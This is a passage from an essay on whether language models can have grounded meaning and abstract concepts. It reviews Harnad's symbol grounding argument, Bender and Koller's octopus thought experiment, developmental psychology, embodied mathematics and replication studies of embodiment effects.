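The graph also doesn't describe how people learn. It assumes that a reader must know every word in a definition to understand it, but people can often understand a definition without knowing every word. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think it almost certainly false that anyone learns one smallest set of words through the senses and all the rest from definitions. They expect people to keep mixing experience with explanation all their lives. But the result does show that a large vocabulary can be built from a small set of grounded words,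 so a theory of grounding doesn't have to find a separate sensory source for "justice", "proof" and every other abstract word.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) raised the same worry about language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how each person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them.

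The octopus manages small talk well. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it turned out. The octopus can't build anything, but it can reply that the catapult is a great idea, because it has seen similar replies to similar messages. Later a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to give her no useful help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

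The argument behind the story goes from form to meaning in four steps.

1. Form is the part of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between a form and what the speaker wants to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. A language model trained only to predict text receives only form.
3. A learner can't discover a relation between two things from examples of just one of them.
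4. Training on form alone therefore can't teach a system meaning.

The story also predicts that the octopus won't be able to give the islander a sensible answer, whereas language models now give sensible answers to similar questions. The octopus heard only two people chatting, while the models learn from an enormous range of writing, much of it about bears. But the four steps don't depend on the octopus answering badly. *Understanding AI* (2024), which rejects Bender and Koller's conclusion, points out that on their view the octopus wouldn't understand meaning even if its predictions were perfectly accurate.

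The third step is the weakest. Scholars who decipher a lost script also start with only the marks, and they sometimes recover the meanings because they know what people tend to write about, such as kings, grain and taxes. The patterns in the text then rule out most of the possible matches. So form carries a lot of information about meaning for a reader who already has candidate meanings. The octopus is supposed to have none, which puts it in the position of Harnad's learner with no first language. Bender and Koller's conclusion follows only if a model can't develop anything that could serve as candidate meanings from the text itself, and that is partly a question for experiments.

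### Why Harnad thinks the models do so well

Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, a long written conversation with GPT-4, admits that nobody, including him, can honestly claim to have expected what ChatGPT can do. But he still thinks that it understands nothing. He attributes its success mainly to the fact that its training text was written by people who could see apples, pick them up and eat them. He calls the model's words "parasitic on the grounding of the authors", just as a dictionary's words depend on what its compilers knew. In December 2025 he put this more bluntly in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (Harnad, 2025), saying that models pass the written Turing test by "cheating" with a superhuman quantity of text from "grounded human heads".

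One of Harnad's guesses about how so much text helps is that the overall pattern of a vast number of sentences might resemble the world in some way that a model can use, even though a single sentence doesn't resemble what it describes ("the cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat). He presents this as a hunch and doesn't test it. If the hunch is right, it weakens his comparison with a dictionary, since the model would be picking up some of the world's structure along with the words.

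Harnad holds that a model lacks indirect as well as direct grounding, because a definition can ground a new word only for someone who already has some grounded words. When a chatbot explains what a zebra is to a child who knows horses and stripes, the child learns something that, in Harnad's view, the chatbot doesn't know. In terms of the eight-word dictionary, the child starts with three grounded words and the chatbot with none, so the chatbot can't use definitions to ground the rest.

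One objection is that language models are neural networks, the kind of system Harnad recommended for connecting names to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that he aimed his 1990 argument only at symbolic AI, although they think a similar problem arises for neural networks. Harnad replies, convincingly, that the network in his proposal received sensory input along with the names. A network given pictures of horses labelled "horse" can learn what distinguishes horses from mules, whereas a network given only text can connect "horse" only with other words. This reply doesn't cover models also trained on images, though Harnad would want a system to handle things as well as see them.

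### How far the regress goes

The dictionary argument proves that definitions can't be the source of every word's meaning. Harnad's view depends on two further claims: the missing link must be sensorimotor, and each user of a word must have made enough of these links personally.

Blondin Massé and colleagues are careful about the first of these claims. They assume that some words already have meaning, which they say humans could either learn through the senses and action or inherit through evolution. Their mathematics would be the same if the meaning came from any other source.

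Harnad makes one exception, for words such as "not", "if" and "or". He says they don't refer to anything and that a learner can pick up how to use them from text alone, so his team's later study left them out. The 2008 paper had included some of them in a 15-word example, where "not" and "or" were two of the five words a learner needed from outside the dictionary. Leaving such words out makes the base smaller, but it also means accepting that a system could acquire them without any senses. That is a sizeable concession in an argument about abstract thought, because logic depends heavily on these words.

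Mathematics may provide another exception. A program can learn to sort numbers into primes and non-primes by being corrected after each mistake, and it can attach the name "prime" to one group. This looks much like Harnad's category learning, but it involves no seeing or touching. Harnad would answer that the program handles only numerals, which stand for numbers because people interpret them that way. But someone who checks on paper whether 7,919 is prime also manipulates numerals. If that person understands "prime" and the program doesn't, the difference must come from something else the person knows, such as how to count apples. Harnad may be right that such knowledge makes the difference, but the regress argument doesn't prove it.

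The claim that each user must make the links personally faces a different objection. Many people who have never been to Paris know that it is the capital of France. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) explain that they rely on writers who have visited the city or who got their information from reliable documents. In *Vector Grounding?*, another exchange that Harnad posted, an anonymous critic applies this idea to language models. The critic suggests that a model's words may be grounded through other people's experience, just as blind people know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them.

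Harnad replies that blind people understand these explanations because they have plenty of direct experience through touch, hearing and movement. Similarly, the reader who has never seen Paris has walked around other towns. This is a good answer to the examples, since neither the blind person nor the reader borrows everything, but it doesn't show that borrowing everything is impossible. The regress requires the chain of definitions to end somewhere, and for a language model's words it ends in the experience of the people who wrote the text. Harnad has to add that a word means something to its user only if the chain ends in that user's own abilities. This is plausible for a book, which contains meaningful words but understands none of them. It is less obvious for a system that can answer questions about the words, draw conclusions from them and correct other people's mistakes. Several rival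 theories of meaning, including Coelho Mollo and Millière's, don't have this requirement.

Harnad also insists that a model has no grounding at all. In the graph, too, a learner who starts with no words never gains any, but only because each word counts as either known or unknown. A learner who had memorised the eight-word dictionary would know that zebras are horses, that horses are animals and that nothing dark is light, without being able to recognise any of them. Harnad would say that this learner has only strings of symbols. *Understanding AI* argues that grounding comes in degrees, in which case the learner might have a little.

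In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, a colleague of Harnad's proposes grounding a chatbot after it has been trained, by giving it a robot body and letting it connect the most important words with real objects. Harnad objects that grounding has to start from the bottom. In his view, a robot must first learn to sort things by acting on them, and until it has done so for about a thousand categories, a language model will be as useless to it as "a bible to a baby". He accepts that the model could speed up learning after that point, which may concede most of what his colleague wanted. If the learner who had memorised the eight-word dictionary later found out, by seeing and doing, what "light", "alive" and "ride" refer to, they would understand the other five words at once, even though they had learned the definitions first.

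## How could a child get from sensing and moving to abstract ideas, and does it follow that every mind must?

Harnad thinks a learner has to start by sorting things through perception and action, and can rely on definitions only later. Human children seem to develop in roughly this order. They grasp, drop and chew things for about a year before they say much, and several more years pass before they can argue about whether a rule is fair. Psychologists and linguists have proposed several ways that handling objects could lead to abstract ideas such as fairness.

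### From grasping to thinking

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that intelligence begins as action. During what he called the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about age two, a baby knows a rattle mainly as something to grasp and shake. The baby tries the same movements on other objects, which Piaget called assimilation. Shaking a full cup spills the drink, so the baby learns to handle cups differently, which Piaget called accommodation.

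Later, the child can perform actions in imagination. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) gives Piaget's example of conservation, the understanding that rearranging things doesn't change how many there are. Young children often say that a row of coins contains more coins once someone has spread it out. An older child can imagine pushing the coins back together and sees that nobody has added any. Piaget thought mathematical and logical thinking grew out of reversible mental actions like this one.

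Researchers have largely given up Piaget's fixed stages, because experiments disagree about when children acquire each ability. Luo and colleagues report that his broader idea, that children build abstract abilities on simple physical ones, still has wide support. But the order in which children acquire abilities doesn't prove that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, most children learn to walk before they read, but reading doesn't depend on walking.

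In *How to Build a Baby* (1992), the American psychologist Jean Mandler proposed a more specific mechanism, in which infants analyse what they perceive and summarise it as image schemas, which are simple sketches of how things are arranged and how they move. A baby may watch milk go into a cup, a toy into a box and a foot into a sock. The scenes look different, but in each one thing goes inside another. An infant who keeps that pattern and drops the rest has the beginnings of a concept of containment. Mandler thinks infants get simple notions of agency, and of the difference between living and lifeless things, in the same way. In *The spatial foundations of the conceptual system*, she adds that language later enriches these concepts and analogy extends them to matters that aren't spatial.

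Mandler argues that babies could learn a great deal by watching, whereas Piaget thought they had to act. If she is right, abstract thought may need some way of perceiving space, but it doesn't obviously need the ability to handle objects.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed, in their theory of conceptual metaphor, that people understand abstract things by analogy with concrete ones. In *A Brief Introduction to the Cognitive Science of the Embodied Mind*, a chapter of *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez explain how this could start. A small child usually feels warm when a parent is affectionate. Because the two experiences keep occurring together, the brain links them, and the child can later understand a phrase like "a warm welcome," which has nothing to do with temperature.

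People also use such metaphors to apply reasoning from one subject to another. Anyone who has packed for a trip knows that if the keys are in the purse and the purse is in the suitcase, the keys are in the suitcase. Lakoff and Núñez think everyday logic begins as this knowledge of containers, which people use when they reason about categories. If Rex is in the category of terriers, and that category is inside the category of dogs, then Rex is a dog.

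A metaphor may not supply the whole of an abstract concept. Winter and Yoshimi (2020), in *Metaphor and the Philosophical Implications of Embodied Mathematics*, recount an objection by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. English speakers describe anger as hot liquid under pressure, but someone who knew only this about anger would hardly understand it. To connect the liquid with anger, a person must already have some idea of anger. Lakoff and Núñez themselves note that people in the West often treat love as a business partnership, with work and profits to share, but that Romeo and Juliet did not. Romeo and Juliet evidently had some other way of thinking about love.

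### Arithmetic with stones and steps

Mathematics is a hard case for this theory because it seems remote from the body. Lakoff and Núñez accept that babies can recognise very small numbers of things from birth, and can do the simplest sums with them. They think people go further by drawing on four kinds of experience: collecting objects, building things out of parts, measuring with a stick and moving along a path. The table compares collecting with moving.

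| Arithmetic | Collecting stones | Walking along a path |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A pile of seven stones | The place seven steps from the start |
| 3 + 4 | Put four stones with three | Walk three steps, then four more |
| 7 − 4 | Take four stones away | Walk four steps back |
| 0 | No pile | The starting place |
| 4 − 7 | Impossible | Three steps behind the start |
| ½ | Not a whole stone | Halfway through a step |

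Both activities explain addition well. A child who puts four stones with three gets seven, and gets seven again by putting three with four, so nobody has to teach the child separately that the order doesn't matter.

Zero and negative numbers are harder to understand as collections of objects. *Embodying Arithmetic* (Lawler and Breck, 1998) quotes an earlier version of the theory in which Lakoff and Núñez concede that a collector has no use for zero as a number, since it is only the absence of a collection. No one can collect minus three stones either. On a path, zero is a place like any other, and negative numbers are places on the far side of it. A child who knows only piles therefore needs a different kind of experience to understand zero and negative numbers.

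Lawler and Breck themselves found a problem with how the theory handles multiplication. Suppose a child collects 31 stones 14 times. The child has to count two things, the stones and the rounds of collecting. Collecting 14 stones 31 times also gives 434, but nothing about collecting explains why the two totals match. Their solution is to have the walker cover an area. The walker takes 31 steps, moves one step sideways, and repeats this until there are 14 rows. Seen from the side, the same rectangle has 31 rows of 14, so the totals have to be equal.

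Walking can't show what −1 × −1 should be, because nobody can take a step minus one times. Mathematicians can get the answer by extending to negative numbers a rule that already holds for positive ones: multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the products.

1. Since 1 + (−1) = 0, it follows that −1 × (1 + (−1)) = 0.
2. Multiplying each part separately gives (−1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 0.
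3. Since −1 × 1 = −1, the other product must be +1.

A bodily picture fits this result. If multiplying by −1 means turning round, two turns leave the walker facing forwards. But someone has to know the right answer to prefer this picture to others. Martinez (2007), summarising his own work in *Publications in the History of Science and Math*, says that mathematicians established some basic rules of this kind essentially by convention. He has also written a book about an arithmetic in which minus times minus is minus. If he is right, mathematicians settled this part of the concept by deciding which rules to keep, and nobody could have discovered it by walking.

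Infinity is the theory's most ambitious case. Nobody has experienced an endless process, but everyone has finished a repetitive one, such as writing a pile of thank-you cards. Lakoff and Núñez suggest that people take the idea of being finished from such tasks, apply it to endless processes such as counting, and so come to think of all the counting numbers as one complete collection. Lakoff and Núñez call this the Basic Metaphor of Infinity.

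But finishing the cards means writing a last card, and there is no last counting number. The learner has to keep the idea of completion but drop the idea of a last step, and the reason probably comes from definitions and proofs rather than the experience of writing cards. Winter and Yoshimi also knew of no experiment that directly tests whether people understand infinity through this metaphor.

### Does movement itself make the difference?

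To find out whether movement causes later abilities, experimenters have to remove it or add it and see what changes. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein removed it for some of the kittens in an experiment. They raised the kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a small carousel in a lighted room for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

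The kittens that rode might have failed the test because they had become timid or listless. Hein and his colleagues checked this in 1970 by letting each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kittens later passed the test with the eye they had used for walking and failed it with the other. Timidity or listlessness could hardly explain this difference, since either should affect performance with both eyes.

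Other researchers had difficulty repeating the original result, however. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues let some passenger kittens watch toy cars race round a track. These kittens learned to judge depth without having walked, so the original passengers may have failed because they had nothing to pay attention to.

Human infants can rarely pick things up at three months. Amy Needham and colleagues helped infants of three to four months do so by giving them Velcro-covered mittens and toys that stuck to the mittens. Parents encouraged the infants to play with the toys for ten minutes a day over two weeks. *The sticky mittens paradigm* reports that the trained infants then reached for toys seven times in four minutes, compared with five times for untrained infants.

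This effect on reaching has proved unreliable. *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens* reports an experiment with 24 infants who trained for 16 days with one type of mitten or the other, and 13 untrained infants. By the end, only the infants with non-sticky mittens touched the toy while looking at it significantly more often than the untrained infants. *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test, with a plan registered in advance, that assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to sticky mittens, watching or no training. The sticky mittens did not help the infants reach.

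The mittens may have a greater effect on how infants understand other people. *Exploring infant action processing*, by Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, describes a 2005 experiment by Jessica Sommerville and colleagues in which three-month-olds watched someone reach for an object. When the person reached for a different object, infants who had used the mittens looked longer, and the others did not. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so the trained infants seem to have understood the person's goal. That is a step towards abstract thought, since nobody can see a goal. But Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff point out that infants who reach more also see more reaching, because they can watch their own hands. They may have learned from seeing the action rather than from performing it.

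Crawling is harder to study because experimenters can't easily decide which infants will crawl. In 1992 Joseph Campos and colleagues reported lowering infants towards the deep side of a visual cliff. Heart rate rose, a sign of wariness, in infants who had some experience of crawling but not in those who couldn't yet crawl. Infants who had got about in wheeled baby walkers also became wary, which suggests that experience of moving around matters, not just maturity. The evidence is weaker for later abilities. Brobeck (2016), in *'Sticky mittens' offer clues to infant development*, notes that walking is associated with a larger vocabulary, but that most evidence for such effects is correlational. A third factor, such as general health, could produce the same pattern.

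Finger counting comes closest to abstract thought. Winter and Yoshimi review studies in which children who are better at telling their fingers apart by touch also tend to be better at mathematics. Children's wrong answers are often off by exactly five, as if they had lost track of a whole hand. Children who learn to do sums on an imagined abacus also get better at mathematics. Fingers and beads seem to help, but these studies don't show that children need one or the other to learn to add. None of the experiments tests whether a child needs movement to understand justice or proof.

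### What infants may know from the start

The American psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants begin with core knowledge, a small set of principles about objects, actions, number, space and social relations, so they don't have to construct everything out of sensation and movement. For example, they expect an object to hold together and to keep existing when it is out of sight. Luo and colleagues note that this knowledge appears very early and in even the most remote cultures, which suggests that it is innate, though infants might just learn it very quickly. Either way, it appears too early to come from language.

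Susan Carey, another American psychologist, applied a similar argument to agency. Her paper *The Origin of Concepts* (2000) replied to Mandler with experiments on 12-month-olds. In one, infants treated dots on a screen as having a goal when one dot seemed to chase another or jump over a barrier to reach it. In another, infants followed the attention of a faceless, shapeless robot if it had responded to them. Neither the dots nor the robot looked like a person or an animal, so the infants must have been judging them by their behavior.

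Mandler can answer that image schemas record patterns of movement. Carey accepts that infants need perception to spot a particular case of one thing pushing another. They disagree about where the concept of a cause or an agent comes from. An infant could need perception to apply such a concept without having learned the concept from perception.

Language seems to help children form new concepts well before they can speak. *Artificial Wordcels*, a blog post about infants and AI, describes experiments in which Fei Xu and her students showed ten-month-olds toys that looked nothing alike and gave them invented names such as "wug". The names led the infants to expect the same noise from toys that shared a name and different noises from toys that didn't.

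Carey gives words an even larger part in her later account of counting. Children first learn "one, two, three, four" like a rhyme. They work out what "one" means, then some months later "two", then "three", with help from their early sense of small numbers. Eventually they realise that each word in the list means one more than the word before, which lets them work out the larger number words. On this account, a child learns a string of nearly meaningless symbols and finds out afterwards what most of them mean. That is awkward for Harnad's view that grounding has to come first, although the child still needs things to count.

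### The argument as a whole

Critics of the Turing test need more than a theory of childhood. The whole argument runs as follows.

1. Children's first concepts come from sensing and acting.
2. Children build all their other concepts, including abstract ones, out of those first concepts.
3. So human abstract concepts depend on sensing and acting.
4. Every possible mind must acquire abstract concepts in this way.
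5. A system that has only words has never sensed or acted.
6. So such a system has no abstract concepts.
7. Intelligence requires abstract concepts.
8. A system that has only words can pass a text test.
9. So a text test cannot show intelligence.

Core knowledge is a problem for premise 1, because if evolution supplied some of an infant's concepts, the infant did not get them from its own experience. A critic can make the weaker claim that first concepts are about things infants sense and act on, which is also true of core knowledge. But then a machine might also acquire such concepts in some other way. Luo and colleagues propose supplying core knowledge to future models through large numbers of artificial training examples, and they see nothing in the models' basic design that would prevent this from working.

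Premise 2 could mean that metaphors help people acquire or use a concept, or that the concept couldn't exist without them. Winter and Yoshimi draw this distinction and conclude that the evidence shows only that metaphors help. If fingers and paths help in the way that stabilisers help a child learn to ride a bicycle, adults may no longer depend on them, and another learner might never need them.

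Even if the critic were right about all this, premises 1 to 3 would describe only human beings. Premise 4 extends them to every possible mind, and no experiment on children can establish that. The conclusion also applies only to systems that have nothing but words, so it doesn't cover robots or language models trained on images.

### Does every mind have to learn as children do?

The computer scientist Casey Kennington thinks language models learn words in the wrong order. In *On the Computational Modeling of Meaning*, Kennington (2023) argues that children first learn words for things around them, then use these to learn abstract words. A model trained only on text has to treat every word as abstract, "apple" as much as "justice".

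Kennington considers the objection that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. He replies that neural networks work so well because engineers took ideas from biology, so copying more of it might help. He also argues that language is so distinctively human that understanding it means understanding how humans acquire it. These are good reasons for engineers to study children, but they don't show that a different method must fail. Concluding that it must would be similar to the mistake of French's islanders, who assumed that anything that flies must fly like their seagulls.

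Luo and colleagues attribute some of the models' weaknesses to a lack of simple early abilities, but they add that this explanation works only if models resemble humans in the relevant ways. Philosophers call an ability multiply realizable if quite different mechanisms can produce it, as a sundial and a quartz watch can both tell the time. If abstract thought is multiply realizable, there may be ways to acquire it other than through childhood.

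One person may picture 7 + 5 as stones and another as steps, yet they agree about what it means and how to use it. This suggests that an abstract concept doesn't consist of bodily experience. If it did, no mind could have the concept without the experience, and Premise 4 would hold. Winter and Yoshimi suggest that creatures with different bodies would develop similar mathematics, because they would all use it to describe the same physical world. If so, no particular kind of body seems necessary. But this doesn't show that a mind could do without any contact with the world, since all of these imagined creatures have contact with it.

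Some people think sensory experience is necessary even for mathematics and programming. Programmers store data in a "stack", where the last item to go in is the first to come out, as with a pile of plates. They also use "queues", which work like a line of people at a shop. Teachers explain vectors as arrows and functions as machines, and mathematicians often reach a new idea through a picture before they can define it. On this view, nobody can really grasp a stack without experience of things like piles of plates, so such comparisons are more than teaching aids. That experience need not come from having a body, because watching enough video might provide it.

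The origin of an idea doesn't settle what a later learner needs. The word "muscle" comes from the Latin for "little mouse", but medical students can learn about muscles without thinking of mice. A stack in programming also has an exact definition, which is that a user can add an item or remove the most recently added one. Language models already write programs that use stacks, so anyone who claims they don't grasp the concept has to explain what grasping it adds to being able to use it.

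Sensorimotor experience may add the ability to invent. Someone who knows how piles, lines and containers behave can draw on that knowledge to form new abstractions, while a system that has only definitions might be limited to applying the old ones. This is the most persuasive part of the case for grounding, because it explains why pictures would matter even in a subject where definitions settle every question. But it is a prediction about what systems without that experience can do, and it could be false.

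### Would the lack of grounding show in conversation?

The critic also faces a dilemma if a machine can discuss proofs, promises and fairness as well as a thoughtful person can. Either conversing that well requires grounding or it doesn't.

If conversation of this quality requires grounding, a machine that passes a test demanding it must have some grounding, wherever that came from. Passing such a test would then be evidence of grounding, and premise 8, that a system without grounding can pass, would be false for that test.

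If abstract thought doesn't require sensorimotor grounding, then an ungrounded machine could find the gap in a proof, or explain why a rule in an unfamiliar game favours one player. A critic who denies that such a machine is intelligent would then have to say what it lacks and why intelligence requires that.

Harnad and Searle would say that the machine's words lack meaning because they aren't about anything for the machine itself. This position is consistent, but it implies that the missing meaning makes no difference to anything the machine writes. The objection would also apply to tests of robots, not just tests that use text, since Searle denied that a robot's body would supply the meaning.

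The critic could instead point to abilities that conversation doesn't use, such as tying a knot. But the critic would then be giving up the claim about abstract concepts, since a machine might be unable to tie a knot and still understand what a proof is.

A better answer is that only some conversations require grounding. People have written a great deal about ordinary life, and a machine that has learned from that writing may talk convincingly about familiar subjects without any grounding. Grounding would matter when the conversation turned to something nobody had written about, like the coconut catapult in Bender and Koller's story. Fairness might be similar. A child who understands fairness can object to a new way of cheating in a game the other children have just made up, and a machine that knew only what people usually call unfair might miss it.

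This answer escapes the dilemma by explaining both how a machine could pass an easy test without grounding and what grounding would add. It also fits the five-minute games, in which interrogators mostly made small talk. But it changes the conclusion, because the fault now lies in familiar questions. An interrogator can ask unfamiliar ones by text, so a text test could in principle show what the critic says it can't. The critic is also predicting that machines that have only words won't keep doing well on really new cases. If they did, the critic would have to accept either that this ability doesn't require grounding or that a machine can get enough grounding from words.

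## Do adults use their senses and movement when they think about abstract things?

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argues in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999) that sensing and moving remain part of adult thinking. They might instead drop out once they have helped a child form a concept, just as adults who learned to add on their fingers can mostly add without them.

### Thinking as partial re-enactment

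When someone looks at a dog, visual areas of the brain become active. Attention selects part of that activity, such as the response to the shape of the ears, and the brain stores a record of it. On Barsalou's theory, thinking about dogs later partly reactivates the same areas. He calls this a simulation. It can be sketchy and unconscious, so it need not involve a mental image. Someone with many stored records can simulate a dog asleep, a dog begging or a dog they have never met, and Barsalou holds that this ability is the concept of a dog.

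Most cognitive scientists of the preceding decades had assumed that concepts are amodal, meaning that their format is not that of any sense or of movement. In an amodal theory, the brain translates what it perceives into a separate code, in which the symbol for a dog resembles a dog no more than the word "dog" does. Barsalou compares amodal symbols to the word "cup" and perceptual symbols to a picture of a cup. Printing the word larger or at an angle doesn't change its meaning, but enlarging or tilting the picture makes the cup look nearer or about to spill.

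If human concepts are amodal, a computer could in principle use the same code as a brain, because that code wouldn't depend on eyes or hands. But on Barsalou's theory, a creature with different senses would have somewhat different concepts.

His theory predicts that thinking about an action uses some of the brain areas that produce it, and that damage to a sensory area harms concepts of things people know mainly through that sense. It also predicts that people respond more slowly when they switch between senses. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people were quicker to confirm that leaves can rustle if they had just confirmed that a blender can be loud than if they had just confirmed that cranberries can be tart.

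Amodal theories don't predict such results, but they can explain them afterwards. For example, a defender could suggest that the brain might store facts about sounds together, so that retrieving one makes the next easier to retrieve. Barsalou counts this flexibility as a weakness, because a theory that can explain any result can't be proved wrong.

Abstract concepts are the hardest case for Barsalou's theory, and he takes truth as an example. Someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud and simulates the scene. They look out of the window, compare the simulation with what they see, and find that it fits. After many comparisons like this, they can simulate the experience of finding a fit, and Barsalou thinks this is one everyday concept of truth. A failed comparison is the basis for falsity. It is also part of anger, since an angry person usually wanted something to happen that didn't.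 He thinks babies begin learning all this before they can talk, whenever a feed does or doesn't arrive as expected.

This account relies on introspection as well as the outer senses. Barsalou says that nobody could represent abstract concepts using only perceptions of the external world. The most important part of his example is the act of comparing, which has no colour, sound or texture. A critic could accept his description of truth and still ask why the things compared must be sights and sounds, since a clerk can compare two columns of figures. Barsalou also acknowledges that showing how people could represent truth this way doesn't show that they do.

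### Action words in the brain and the hand

Most of the experiments use concrete words. Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004), in *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*, had 14 people silently read 150 verbs in an MRI scanner, 50 each for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The readers didn't know the purpose of the experiment, and the researchers discouraged them from moving. In separate scans, the same people moved their tongue, fingers and feet, which showed the researchers where each person's brain controls those movements.

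Arm words activated some of the same areas as finger movements, and leg words some of the same areas as foot movements. The area that face words activated was next to the one for tongue movements but didn't overlap with it. The researchers suggest this is because many of the face words, such as "bite" and "chew", involve the jaw more than the tongue.

The sample was small. The researchers also chose each brain area because it responded to one kind of word, then used the same scans to compare all three kinds there, which tends to exaggerate differences. The overlap with movement is stronger evidence because it rests on the separate scans.

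Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza, two critics of embodied theories, explain results like these differently. A reader might understand "kick" in an amodal code, after which activity spreads to the brain areas that move the leg. Similarly, reading the word "lemon" can make someone's mouth water, but the saliva isn't part of the word's meaning. Supporters of embodiment reply that the activity starts too early to be an after-effect. In one study, words such as "telephone" produced a response linked to the brain's hearing areas about 150 milliseconds after they appeared. But activity can spread through a brain very quickly, so even a response this early could be an after-effect. Hauk and colleagues themselves suggest that words and actions become linked because people so often encounter them together, which could happen under either theory.

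Another approach is to test whether understanding a sentence interferes with a real movement. Glenberg and Kaschak (2002), in *Grounding language in action*, asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved a hand towards themselves after reading "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people, they were 155 milliseconds faster on answers that took about 1.8 seconds. Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect, and it became one of the best-known findings in favour of embodiment.

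The effect did not replicate in a much larger study. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories and analysed the answers of 1,278 people, in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Both original researchers took part. The team published its plan in advance, including a rule that an effect below about 50 milliseconds would be too small to be of interest. Participants held down a button while they listened to a sentence and let go when they were ready to answer. The table gives the average time before native English speakers let go.

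| Sentence | Answer by moving towards the body | Answer by moving away |
|---|---|---|
| "Art handed you the pen" and similar | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| "You handed Art the pen" and similar | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

Matching and mismatching answers both took 1,935 milliseconds on average. No laboratory found a reliable effect in either native speakers or people who had learned English as a second language.

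Körner and colleagues, including Glenberg, defend a smaller version of the effect. They cite an analysis of earlier experiments in which a match slightly sped up answers given soon after the key words and slightly slowed later ones. They speculate that some people in the large replication answered early and others late, so the two effects cancelled out. That may be right, and experimenters could test it by fixing the timing beforehand. Until they do, defenders of the effect can explain an advantage, a disadvantage or no difference, which is what Barsalou complained of in amodal theories.

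Their best positive evidence comes from invented words. Some people read that a "mende" is a head with a fine net of electrodes in it, and others read that it is a mechanical foot. They then judged sentences such as "You scratch your mende" by moving a hand up or down. People were faster when the direction matched the meaning they had learned, up for the head and down for the foot. The effect was small (about 0.15 standard deviations), but it appeared in two large runs.

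Nobody had seen or touched a mende, so readers must have got the bodily association from its definition. Harnad thinks someone can learn "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes" in the same way. It works here because the readers already knew about heads and feet.

Even a reliable effect might not depend on the meaning of the whole sentence. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that sentences like "Andy delivered the pizza to you" end with words that people associate with movement towards themselves. The words "to you" could prompt the hand movement even if the reader doesn't simulate a delivery.

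### Does moving change how people think about time?

Time is a better test than kicking because nobody can see or touch it. English speakers describe time in terms of space, as when they look forward to a holiday or put a bad year behind them. To find out whether they also think of it that way, experimenters tell them that next Wednesday's meeting has been "moved forward two days" and ask which day it will now take place. The(question) wording is ambiguous. People who think of themselves as travelling through time tend to answer Friday, since forward for them means further into the future. Those who think of events as coming towards them tend to answer Monday. Without prompting, English speakers split almost evenly between the two answers.

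Lera Boroditsky found in 2000 that she could shift the answers by first getting people to think about objects in space. People who had thought about moving objects were more likely to answer Monday. FORRT's entry on *Metaphoric structuring*, in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the finding and records it as a success. A large collaboration carried it out in 2016. Duffy and Evans (2016) describe later experiments by Boroditsky and Michael Ramscar in which thinking about their own movement towards something encouraged people to see themselves as travelling through time.

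If this happens because the concept of time draws on bodily movement, real movement should have at least as much effect as imagined movement. In *Does movement influence representations of time and space?*, Loeffler, Raab and Cañal-Bruland (2017) had people walk forwards on a treadmill, walk backwards on it or stand still for several minutes before answering the question. Among the 198 people whose answers counted, the proportions saying Monday and Friday were practically the same in all three groups. The researchers calculated that the data favoured walking having no effect over it having one by about 25 to 1. Walking through open space made no difference either. Boroditsky and her colleagues had earlier found a similar result with people who rode an office chair across a room or pulled it towards themselves on a rope.

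So thinking about motion changes the answer, but moving apparently doesn't. This is good evidence that people use ideas about space to reason about time, but much weaker evidence that they use their bodies, because the ideas about space could be amodal.

People also arrange time from left to right. In a typical experiment, they press one key for words about the past and another for words about the future, and English speakers are faster when the left-hand key stands for the past. *The Space–Time Congruency Effect* (von Sobbe, Scheifele and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of the published experiments. The average effect was moderate (0.46 standard deviations) when people judged whether something was past or future, but not reliably different from zero when they judged something else, such as whether the sentence made sense. FORRT's entry on *Horizontal spatial representations of time*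 lists a replication of a related effect with the same pattern.

People may therefore use the line to remember which key is which, without needing it to understand "yesterday". However, Scheifele (2018), in *A Replication of "Processing time shifts affects the execution of motor responses"*, found that sentences about large jumps in time affected movements automatically, though sentences about small jumps did not. The direction of the line probably comes from writing, since it tends to run the other way for people who read from right to left. Reading involves the eye and hand, but it is a cultural habit, and people had concepts of past and future long before anyone wrote.

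### What damage and stimulation add

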